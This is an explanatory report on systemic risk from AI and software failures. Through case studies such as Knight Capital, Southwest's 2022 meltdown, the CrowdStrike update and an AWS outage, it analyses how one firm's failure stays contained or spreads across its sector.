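# When one firm's AI failure spreads to its sector and when it stays contained

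## What it means for one firm's failure to spread

Banks, insurers and airlines use artificial intelligence (AI) to approve loans, price policies, detect fraud and plan schedules. When such a system fails, the harm may stop at the firm that runs it or reach many others in the same line of business. Economists who study banking have long distinguished idiosyncratic effects, which stay largely within one institution, from systemic effects, which reach several. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this distinction through the financial literature and quotes Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In this report, a failure is firm-specific if its losses fall almost wholly on one firm and its customers, and sector-wide if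 it impairs many firms in the same line of business at about the same time.

Financial stability depends on most failures being firm-specific. If two banks each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in 10,000. That chance rises towards 1 in 100 as the banks' failures increasingly share the same causes. AI agents are systems that take actions instead of only making predictions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj, 2026) argues that they undermine the assumption of independent failures when many agents share one foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build more specific tools.

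An AI-driven incident is harm that begins in one of four ways. The system may give a wrong output, as when a lending model approves people who cannot repay. It may take an unwanted action, such as a trade that nobody at the firm intended. Someone may tamper with it, for example by corrupting a fraud detector's training data. Or it may stop working. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an OECD paper, uses a broader definition that also includes cases where the system works as intended but a person misuses it or relies on it too heavily.

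### Four ways in which several firms come to harm

A common cause is one fault or event that hits several firms directly, without passing from one to another. Engineers worked out the idea in detail for nuclear plants, where safety depends on backup parts not failing together. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) gives the example of two pressure relief valves that both fail to open because someone set their opening pressure too high. The database counts an event as a common-cause failure if it meets four conditions: two or more components fail or degrade, the failures happen close enough together in time to endanger the plant's task, a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism explain them, and they lie within the component's defined boundary. The coupling mechanism is whatever exposes several parts to the same cause. Among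 firms, it might be a software supplier or a widely used set of training data.

Transmission is harm that passes from the firm that failed first to another firm through a link between them. The engineering counterpart is a cascade. In the Commission's example, a valve on a pump's suction line stays shut, so the pump starts without enough flow and breaks. In *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues compare definitions of a cascade and find that all of them include an initial event, propagation and escalation. They add that components can depend on one another without a cascade, because one component's failure may only slow a neighbouring one down.

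Correlated behaviour means that firms act alike at the same time, so that their actions add up instead of cancelling out. The firms don't need to be linked. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, describes how lenders whose AI systems have similar designs, data and objectives can make correlated decisions "even absent direct financial linkages". There doesn't have to be a fault either, since each firm's action may be sensible on its own. Firms could also act alike while using many different suppliers, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists correlated behaviour by agents separately from dependence on a few cloud and model providers.

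A failure can also spread through outsiders, when customers, investors, insurers or regulators see one firm fail and change how they treat the others. In September 2008, one money market fund (a type of fund that holds short-term debt and that investors treat much like a bank account) became insolvent through its exposure to the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Investors then pulled money out of money market funds in general, as *Information Contagion and Systemic Risk* recounts.

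Hałaj and Hipp (2024) draw these distinctions differently in *Decomposing Systemic Risk*. They split the risk to Canadian banks into contagion, common exposures and bank-specific risk, and they count contagion through falling asset prices and investor sentiment as well as through contracts. Their results give a reason to keep common exposures separate, because among the largest banks these exposures grew over the study period while bank-specific risk fell. They suspect that Basel III, the international capital and liquidity rules adopted after 2008, made individual banks sturdier but also more alike.

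Two firms share a common cause of harm if firm B would have been harmed even if firm A had been sound. If B would otherwise have been unharmed, something passed from A to B, which is transmission. The two call for different remedies. *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure* recommends removing whatever couples the parts to address a common cause, and placing a barrier on the path between them to stop transmission. Making each firm more reliable helps less against a common cause than it appears to. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that better components fail less often, but the fraction of failures that have a common cause does not necessarily fall.

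The test is harder to apply in some cases. Firm B may already have been in trouble and suffer more because A failed as well. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), using a classification by Peerenboom, calls such failures "escalating", and for these it is useful to ask how much B would have lost if A had not failed. Suppliers are also hard to classify. The convention here is to count only firms in the same line of business, so if a cloud company goes down and ten banks stop, the cloud company is outside the sector and its fault is a common cause. If suppliers counted as part of the sector, the same event could be called transmission. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board, similarly describe many small institutions that depend on one large hub, and not on each other, as a case of common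 exposure.

The test also cannot distinguish transmission from a panic among depositors, since in both cases B would have been spared if A had been sound. To distinguish them, one has to ask whether the harm reached B through a link between the firms or through the judgement of people outside them.

### A bank that approves bad loans

Suppose bank A builds its own lending model, and the model counts one-off payments as regular salary. The bank uses it to lend $1 billion and loses $300 million. The bank survives because its loss-absorbing capacity, the capital and cash it can lose or use before it fails to pay others, is $500 million. Its shareholders are poorer and some borrowers have debts they cannot repay, but new applicants can go to one of ten rivals while the bank repairs the model. This failure is firm-specific. Each variation below changes one fact in this example.

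*The bank rents the model from a supplier that also serves the ten rivals.* If all eleven lend on the same scale, they lose $3.3 billion between them. No bank fails, since each can absorb its $300 million loss, but each has used up three-fifths of its cushion. All eleven must stop using the model at the same moment, so applicants have nowhere else to go. Bank A's soundness would not have helped anyone, because the fault lay with the supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that individual firms cannot see such a shared dependency on their own or remove it with their own controls. An outage or a security hole in the rented model would also affect all eleven banks at once.

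*The rivals have their own models, which make the same error.* Perhaps all eleven teams used similar data. The direct losses are the same as with the rented model and the cause is again common, but there is no single supplier to inspect or update to withdraw, so every team has to find the mistake itself. Hacker and colleagues distinguish these two situations as single-model and multi-model risks. The outcome depends heavily on error correlation, the degree to which two models' mistakes coincide, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When it is near 0, other banks will usually refuse a borrower whom bank A wrongly accepts. When it is near 1, that borrower can take a loan from all eleven banks and default on every one, although a single loan might have been affordable. The banks' decisions then cause harm in combination, so the common cause has produced correlated behaviour too.

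*The rivals lend soundly but hold the same bonds as bank A, and everyone sells together.* Bank A sells bonds to raise cash, and the price drops by 2 per cent. A rival with $5 billion of those bonds loses $100 million, which it can absorb. But if the drop pushes all ten rivals past their internal risk limits and they sell as well, the price might end up 10 per cent lower. Each rival with $5 billion of the bonds would then have lost $500 million, its entire cushion. Economists call this a fire sale, meaning forced selling that lowers prices and so causes losses to others who hold the same assets, including pension funds that never used AI. The selling would not have started if bank A had been sound, so the test indicates that harm passed from A to the rest, even though four-fifths of each rival's loss came from the rivals' own selling.

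*Bank A owes the rivals $2 billion.* The bank absorbs its $300 million loss and still pays its debts in full, so the rivals lose nothing. This is the kind of case Zhao and colleagues mean when they say that dependence need not produce a cascade. The debt harms the rivals only if the bank's loss is also larger. If it loses $700 million, it is $200 million short, and its counterparties, the firms on the other side of its loans and contracts, have to bear the difference. How the shortfall is divided among them depends on who owes what to whom across the network. A rival with little capital to absorb its share could fail next.

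*Depositors suspect similar banks.* Here the rivals have good models, different bonds and no claims on bank A, but their customers read about the bad loans and withdraw their money anyway. Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw on demand, so even a sound bank can run out of cash, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a run on one bank quickly spreads to others. Even without a run, Hałaj and Hipp note, a bank's borrowing costs can rise if investors think it is linked to a bank in distress. Depositors may have good reason to worry. *Information Contagion and Systemic Risk* argues that bad news about one bank can carry real information about another, because the two may share exposures or owe each other money. Depositors who read that bank A's model failed also cannot tell whether other banks rent the same one.

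### How to measure spread

The number of firms affected is the easiest measure to collect and the crudest. The share of the sector's service lost is also needed, because three banks that handle 60 per cent of a country's payments matter more than thirty that handle 2 per cent. A third measure is the money lost outside the firm where the trouble began. In the starting case above, that loss is zero. In the fire sale, the ten rivals alone lose $5 billion, compared with $300 million of bad loans at bank A.

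The fourth is time to recover, which depends on the kind of damage the failure did. A pump that has lost its electricity supply works again when the power returns, but a pump damaged by running without flow stays broken even after someone fixes the valve. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the two in different classes for that reason. Similarly, a bank whose rented model goes offline mostly recovers when the model comes back, but correcting a model that made bad loans does not bring the money back. Software faults can fall in between. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows machines in July 2024, and according to Cecchetti and colleagues, each needed repair by hand.

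Incident records rarely allow all four measurements. The OECD framework of Perset and colleagues has 29 fields, including optional ones for economic losses, the number of affected stakeholders and how widely the system was deployed, from a pilot project to several sectors or countries. No field records when service returned or how the losses were divided between the first firm and everyone else.

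The size of the first firm's loss is a poor guide to whether its failure will spread. Bank A could lose $450 million, nearly its whole cushion, and still pay every creditor. A fault that cost eleven banks $5 million each would cause a far smaller loss, but if it also stopped all their lending for a week, it would be a sector-wide failure. The first firm's loss depends on how much it staked on the system, whereas the spread depends on what other firms share with it, what it owes them and how much they can absorb. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had one-eighteenth of the assets of JPMorgan Chase, according to a newspaper report that Hałaj and Hipp quote, yet investors began to avoid similar banks.

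### Evidence from failures without AI

Much of the best-measured evidence on how failures spread comes from automated trading, cloud and software outages, and networks of bank debt. Some of these cases involved no AI, but they are still informative because the later steps in the spread do not depend on how the trouble started. A rival owed $200 million by a failed bank loses the same amount whether a model or a loan officer approved the bank's bad loans, and a bond's price responds to the volume of selling, whatever prompted it.

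The comparison with outages is weakest on detection. Firms notice an outage within minutes and start to respond, but wrong AI outputs look like ordinary ones. Cecchetti and colleagues list the difficulty of detecting AI errors among the technology's main risks. A lending model can make errors for weeks or months before enough borrowers miss payments for anyone to notice, and if eleven banks use it, all eleven add bad loans every day. Studies of outages therefore tend to understate how much damage can build up before anyone reacts. They may also overstate the value of a backup supplier, because a firm won't switch until it knows something is wrong.

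Cecchetti and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost trust in it faster than they did in a human who made one. They think the discovery of a flaw in a widely used model could set off a run on positions that firms took on its advice. If so, a panic over a model could be worse than past panics over human misjudgement, though the evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments rather than bank runs.

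## Failures that stayed inside one firm

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error that lasted 45 minutes, and no other firm failed with it. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares so that other investors can trade immediately. It handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The faulty program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but few contained failures are as well documented, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

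### Knight Capital, August 2012

The fault lay in Knight's order router, a program that received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

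In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

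When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the router, so the orders continued. Then the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

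Knight had pushed up the prices of what it bought and then had to sell for less. Wagner (2012) reported a final trading loss of $461.1 million, plus a $143 million charge for the damage to Knight's brand and competitive position. The firm's revenue for the whole previous quarter was $289 million, according to *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012).

Some of the harm spread beyond Knight. The SEC found 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors in those stocks paid or received the wrong price, though some of them gained. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks (IEEE Spectrum, *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*). *Slow-moving capital and execution costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam, 2021) found that stocks in which Knight built up large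 positions moved by about 4 per cent and returned to normal within a day, but large investors such as funds paid more to trade them for over a week. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected stocks widened by as much as a third.

These costs were small and temporary, and they did not spread far beyond the stocks Knight had traded. One likely reason is that its purchases and sales almost balanced. Overall, Knight bought only about $350 million more in shares than it sold, whereas the flash crash of 2010 and Citigroup's trading error of 2022 both involved heavy one-sided selling.

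Knight itself nearly failed in the days that followed. Some brokers sent their orders elsewhere, and the firm depended on funding that lenders could withdraw from one day to the next. Knight Capital Group (2012) told its stockholders that the trading loss had led to "a loss of customer and counterparty confidence and liquidity crisis". It needed new money before markets opened on Monday 6 August, too soon for the stockholder vote that exchange rules normally required. Six investors put in $400 million for about 73 per cent of the company. Knight Capital Group announced that day that they included TD Ameritrade, a broker that sent it orders, and GETCO, a rival market maker. Knight had also turned down a $500 million loan from Citadel, another competitor, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

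The rescue worked quickly. Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* reported that two large brokerages had resumed sending orders, although Knight's trading volume for August as a whole still fell by just over a third, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012). Knight combined with GETCO in July 2013. That October the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

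Knight lacked a limit that cuts off trading when a position grows too large. Such a limit would also stop an AI agent that placed orders like Knight's, because it works without anyone knowing why the position is growing.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest's breakdown began with a winter storm that also affected its rivals. The storm reached Denver on 21 December 2022 and moved east over the next few days. Watterson, Southwest's chief operating officer, told a US Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023) that the airline had to cancel almost its whole schedule at its two largest stations, Denver and Chicago Midway. A quarter of its flight crews start work at those two airports. Crews usually fly three-day assignments around the country, so when a crew can't leave Denver on Thursday, flights in other cities on Friday and Saturday also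 lack a crew.

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well ahead of a storm. This time the weather was worse than forecast, and the airline cancelled many flights shortly before departure. Each late cancellation changed some crew's schedule, and staff couldn't record the changes as fast as they came in. The crew-assignment program, SkySolver, was good at planning ahead but had no way to enter changes after the fact, so it worked from outdated crew schedules. Watterson insisted that the software never stopped working. It did keep running, but it could no longer find crews for the flights that needed them.

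By Christmas, schedulers were matching crews to aircraft by hand. Murray (2023), who led the Southwest pilots' union, told the same hearing that between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers to reach their next assignment, and that the airline flew 517 empty flights to put aircraft and crews back in position. Southwest cut its schedule by two-thirds from 27 to 29 December to reset the network, and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

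Much of the disruption was specific to Southwest. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2023), Southwest cancelled 14.6 per cent of its domestic flights that December, compared with 1.8 per cent at American, 1.9 per cent at JetBlue and 2.9 per cent at Delta. Alaska Airlines had the second-highest rate, at 7.6 per cent. From 24 to 31 December Southwest cancelled 14,042 flights, while all the other reporting airlines together cancelled about 5,400. The bad weather was mostly over by then, and Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that more than 13,000 of Southwest's 16,700 cancellations came after the storm had ended.

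The storm would have disrupted the other airlines however well Southwest had prepared, but the collapse of crew scheduling was a separate failure that the storm set off only at Southwest. That collapse stranded over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the airline put its own costs at more than $1.1 billion before the penalty. Southwest kept its place in the market. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the fine in recognition of Southwest's investment in its operations, and noted that the airline now ranked third of the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights.

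SkySolver automates decisions, but neither Watterson nor Murray described it as machine learning. Its failure is still relevant to AI systems that plan or schedule, because they can run as designed and still give useless answers when their data are out of date.

### Zillow, Air Canada and Commonwealth Bank

Statistical models played a larger part in the failure at Zillow, an American property website. Its Zillow Offers programme bought houses from their owners, made light repairs and resold them, so its profit depended on forecasting each house's resale price some months ahead. In 2021 Zillow paid too much for thousands of houses. It announced in November that it would close the programme, cut about a quarter of its staff and write down the value of its houses by $304 million. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, though the losses also depended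 on how many houses managers decided to buy based on those forecasts.

Opendoor and Offerpad ran similar businesses with their own pricing models, and both continued to buy houses after Zillow stopped. Zillow's sale of its remaining 7,000 or so houses could hardly have lowered prices enough to hurt them, in a year when Americans bought roughly six million existing homes. But the rivals' survival doesn't prove that their models were sound. When mortgage rates rose in 2022 and the housing market weakened, Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion and another competitor, Redfin, closed its home-buying business. Those losses came from a shared exposure to house prices and would have happened even if Zillow had never bought a house.

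The smallest case involved one passenger, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died. In November 2022 he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

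Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably simpler than the ones companies use now. Other passengers may have received the same wrong answer, so the error could have cost Air Canada more than one refund. Air Canada would still have borne that cost alone, because the error concerned a policy that no other airline had.

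A dispute at Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, also stayed inside the firm. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls staff had to answer. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. The known harm fell on the bank's own employees, and other banks had no reason to change anything.

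### Four conditions, and the cases that break them

These cases suggest four conditions that keep a failure inside one firm: only that firm uses the faulty part, the firm or its rescuers can absorb the loss, customers can go elsewhere, and the fault stops before others have to respond. Only the ability to absorb the loss clearly holds in every case.

Southwest does not meet the condition that the faulty part is private. GE Digital, an outside supplier, made SkySolver, and Southwest's executives acknowledged that other US airlines used it. Murray testified that those airlines got through the same storm with it "without issue". Murray, a union leader, had an interest in blaming Southwest's management, but the cancellation figures fit that account. Southwest's combination of programs and procedures was private, however. The airline ran SkySolver alongside a separate program that rearranged aircraft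 and passengers without properly taking crews into account, so the two could produce conflicting plans.

Watterson said the software itself couldn't record past changes, and GE Digital wrote a patch to fix this. Other airlines may have had the same gap and never noticed, because they didn't have thousands of late cancellations to enter. If so, the failure stayed at Southwest partly because no other airline put the same load on the program. Similarly, a flaw in an AI model that several banks rent could show up first at the bank with the most unusual customers.

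Knight could not absorb its loss for long without outside money, and it could get that money because the fault was confined to its own systems. GETCO and TD Ameritrade had money to invest because their systems had worked normally on 1 August. If the faulty code had come from a supplier that also served GETCO, GETCO would have needed rescuing too. Southwest did not need outside money. It made a profit of $533 million in 2022, even after the $800 million in losses that it attributed to that year's breakdown.

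The evidence on whether customers can go elsewhere is mixed. Knight's largest customers could switch within hours, but a former TD Ameritrade employee told Popper that smaller banks and brokers might struggle to replace Knight at once. *The Rogue Algorithm and Its Discontents*, an earlier version of the work by Bogousslavsky and colleagues, points to a similar difficulty on the exchange. Stocks for which Knight was the official market maker became harder to trade, even if the error had barely affected them, and stayed so until another firm took over the role.

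Southwest cancelled more than two-thirds of its flights each day in the worst week of its failure (Mollman, *The Southwest Airlines debacle made (some of) its rivals do the unthinkable*, 2022). It was Christmas, so other airlines had few empty seats, and some travellers found fares at three or four times the usual level (Michigan Public, 2022). United and Frontier capped their fares, but Frontier was already "running almost completely full", a company director told Axios (*What other airlines are doing amid Southwest's travel chaos*, 2022). The failure did not spread to those airlines because a full aircraft cannot take more passengers. The rivals sold more tickets, and the people who found no seat bore the harm. The lack of alternatives made the failure worse for customers without making it sector-wide. It might spread a failure in a business where rivals can't turn customers away, such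 as a payments network that has to process whatever its members send.

The requirement that a fault stop before others have to respond is the hardest to define. Knight's error lasted 45 minutes and Southwest's disruption more than a week, while Zillow overpaid for months. After Knight's error, brokers rerouted orders and the exchange cancelled trades, but these responses limited the damage. The important factor seems to be how fast other firms could react in ways that add to the harm. That can take seconds in share trading. It takes longer in housing because each sale takes weeks to complete, and rivals could adjust their offers while Zillow was still selling its houses.

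### What contained cases can't prove

Firms have little reason to publicise a failure that harmed only themselves, so the known cases are unrepresentative. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, ten months before its famous error, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday morning. The SEC's order describes this loss only because the agency was investigating the much larger one. Southwest had a smaller crew-scheduling breakdown in October 2021 that cost $75 million, and Murray cited it to show that managers had ignored a warning. The Air Canada case is public because a customer pursued a claim of $880, and the Commonwealth Bank case because a union objected. Many similar errors must have ended with a quiet refund or a software fix. Contained failures therefore look rarer, and on average more expensive, than they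 are.

Even with a larger collection of contained failures, testing the four conditions would require failures that spread, chosen without first checking whether the conditions held. Suppose nine in ten contained failures involved private software. If the same were true of failures that spread, we would have no evidence that private software helps contain them. Southwest comes closest to a controlled comparison, because other airlines faced the same storm in the same week and some used the same crew program. But those airlines' scheduling never collapsed, so the comparison helps explain why Southwest failed much more than why its failure didn't spread.

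## Suppliers that many firms share

A shared supplier is an outside company whose software, computing or AI model several firms in a sector depend on. A single fault at the supplier can cause failures at several of these firms, but the damage can range from a few lost minutes at one bank to a week of cancelled flights. Sharing a supplier does not by itself make a failure spread. Other airlines used the same crew program as Southwest and came through the same storm.

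### How a supplier's fault becomes a sector's

Suppose four of a country's ten banks rent a fraud-screening model from the same supplier. A fault in the model can directly harm only those four banks. But if they handle 70 per cent of the country's payments, most people who make a payment on the day of a fault will depend on one of them. The useful measure of the supplier's market share is therefore how much business runs through it, not how many customers it has.

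A faulty software update can harm many firms at the same time. Suppliers often send the same new code to every customer within minutes, before anyone who finds a mistake can warn the others. By contrast, ten banks with the same brand of generator would rarely lose power together, because machines wear out one at a time. If an AI model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can change it without installing anything at the bank. Suppliers can limit the damage by sending an update to 1 per cent of customers first. This works well for a fault that crashes machines, because the first customers complain at once, but badly for a screening model that has become slightly worse at recognising one kind of fraud, since the losses might take weeks to appear.

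When the model stops responding, the bank's own system must still handle each payment. It can hold them all until the model works again, which stops customers from paying rent and leaves recipients at other banks without the money. It can let them all through unchecked, which keeps money moving but helps any criminal who has heard about the outage. Or it can pass them to staff, who might manage 5,000 of the million that arrive each day. A bank that lets small payments through and has staff check the largest will suffer much less from the same outage than a bank that holds everything.

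A bank that rents models from two suppliers may still lose both at once if both run on the same cloud (computing rented over the internet). *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes five layers in the supply of AI: chips, cloud services, training data, foundation models and the applications that customers see. Some companies are active in all five. A bank that buys an application may know little about the layers underneath. Ordinary software has the same problem. When Google's cloud failed in June 2025, it also disrupted Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, because one of Cloudflare's storage services ran partly on another company's cloud.

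How long the harm lasts depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully a firm or its customers can switch to another provider. A programmer can redirect requests from one AI model to another in minutes. But the new model will give different answers, so a bank that set its fraud threshold to suit the old one has to reset it and test the result. The European Systemic Risk Board, in a report on frontier AI models (ESRB (2026)), notes that regulation requires financial institutions to follow set processes for testing, validation and managing changes, which can slow urgent defensive measures. The alternative supplier also needs spare capacity, and one that could probably take on a single bank may not have room for four large banks on the same morning.

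### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, just after midnight in New York, it sent its customers' Windows machines a small file describing new attack patterns. Using the file required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it was not allowed to use and crashed. Because the software ran inside the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

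CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that couldn't start usually couldn't download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The harm was far out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

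Customers could run an older version of CrowdStrike's software and let others discover the faults in a new release. This did not protect them from the crash, because CrowdStrike sent files of attack patterns to every version at once to respond quickly to new threats. Its tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first item. CrowdStrike later promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived. The software also contains machine-learning models, but they did not cause the crash. Suppliers of AI security tools also have to decide how quickly to release updates, since a slower release gives attackers more time but a faster one lets a mistake affect more customers before it is found.

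American, Delta and United all stopped departures on the first morning. KLM suspended most of its flights, and staff at the Indian airline IndiGo wrote boarding passes by hand, but Southwest and Alaska kept flying almost normally. American was close to its usual schedule by the next day, and United recovered over the following few days. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, which disrupted travel for about 1.3 million passengers, and put the cost at $500 million.

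### Why Delta took days longer

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The airline also said one of its crew-tracking programs could not process all the changes the shutdown caused. Like Southwest in December 2022, Delta had aircraft and crews but for days could not match them to each other.

In October 2024 Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. Delta argued that a test on one computer would have revealed the fault, and that the file had reached its machines even though Delta had turned off automatic updates.

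CrowdStrike apologised for the update but denied responsibility for how long Delta's disruption lasted. Its lawyers wrote that other airlines had recovered much faster, that Delta had turned down on-site help, and that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability at less than $10 million. Microsoft, which Delta had also threatened to sue, said that Delta had apparently not modernised its technology as American and United had. It added that the crew program probably ran on other companies' systems, not Windows. Delta replied that it had spent billions of dollars on technology since 2016, and that CrowdStrike's chief executive had offered help only on the fourth day, when nearly all of Delta's critical systems were working again. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass.

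The companies disagree more about blame than about the order of events. The same update disrupted both Delta and American on 19 July, but American recovered in about a day, so most of Delta's delay after that came from something particular to Delta. That cause is less clear, because Delta and Microsoft disagree about which technology the crew program used, and each had a financial interest in its own answer.

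If a court upheld the cap on CrowdStrike's liability, Delta would have to bear about 98 per cent of a $500 million loss even if CrowdStrike had caused all of it. A supplier's promise of compensation may therefore add almost nothing to a bank or airline's capacity to absorb losses.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from data centres that it groups into regions. On 20 October 2025, shortly before 8 a.m. in London, customers lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service, in the northern Virginia region. Two copies of an automated program were updating the list of network addresses that other computers use to find the database. One copy ran late and replaced the current list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no address.

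Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted about 15 hours because other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB. The system that manages the servers Amazon rents out had lost contact with many of them, and it became overloaded when it tried to reconnect them all at once.

In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. All three brands belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so these reports are evidence of trouble at only one banking group. In the United States, the online banking company Chime, the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase also had problems. Other banks may have had trouble that outsiders didn't notice, because the public reports came largely from customers who couldn't log in.

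Using a region far from the fault protected customers only partly. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions, including changes to user permissions, depended on the Virginia region, so a bank that kept its data in London could still depend on Virginia. But Amazon runs its regions largely separately, and customers with no link to Virginia were mostly unaffected. A fault in software that every region shares could have done far more damage.

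An automated system started this outage without human approval. AI did not cause it, but some AI products failed because of it. The AI search company Perplexity went offline, and its chief executive attributed the failure to Amazon. A bank that used Perplexity would have lost an AI tool that day even though nothing was wrong with the model.

### A cyberattack on a supplier to banks

Reports of an outage usually identify which firms lost service, but rarely how much harm those firms then passed on. Kotidis and Schreft (2023) measured both in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, using confidential Federal Reserve records of a multi-day attack on a company that supplied core services to American banks. The company took its systems offline to limit the damage. More than 50 institutions then lost their usual way of sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's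 system for payments between banks. The study withholds the supplier's name and the attack's date and exact length to protect confidentiality.

Kotidis and Schreft's most important record was a list of the supplier's customers, which they call users. They combined it with daily records of individual Fedwire payments, loans between financial institutions, emergency borrowing from the Federal Reserve and banks' reserves there. The average user was among the largest tenth of American banks by assets, but none of the very largest banks, which send most Fedwire payments, were users.

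The study uses a difference-in-differences model, which subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users, to avoid confusing the attack's effects with those of other events that week. For each pair of sending and receiving banks, it compares payments with those on the same weekday a week earlier. It also compares users with non-users that were paying the same bank on the same day. The method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the attack, and Kotidis and Schreft found no diverging trends before or after it.

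| Period | Fall in number of payments sent by users, relative to non-users | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle days, on average | 13% | 20% |
| Last day, all users | 11% | 18% |
| Last day, users still without service | 27% | 46% |

These large falls had little effect on the payment system as a whole. Users normally sent only 0.7 per cent of the value of Fedwire payments, so a 46 per cent fall disrupted about 0.32 per cent of the total. Ten banks send 60 per cent of all Fedwire payments, and the same fault at a supplier to those ten could have caused a far bigger disruption.

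The figure of 0.32 per cent may be somewhat low. The model estimates an average change across pairs of banks, whereas the total value that users sent fell by 72 per cent from the week before. Kotidis and Schreft found a similar fall when they compared the first day with the same day a month or a year earlier, so an unusual week probably does not explain it. If the attack caused the whole fall, it disrupted about 0.5 per cent of Fedwire payments. That is still a small share, but it would mean that the users' emergency measures saved less than half of their payments on the first day.

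Those measures began with slower ways of reaching Fedwire. Users could enter payments on a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, which usually accepted three transactions per call. Without these alternatives, they would have sent nothing through Fedwire. But staff needed advance authorisation, security tokens and keywords, and not every bank was ready. The share of users sending at least one payment fell from 93 per cent on a normal day to 74 per cent on the first day of the attack, and more than 6 per cent sent none until the attack was over.

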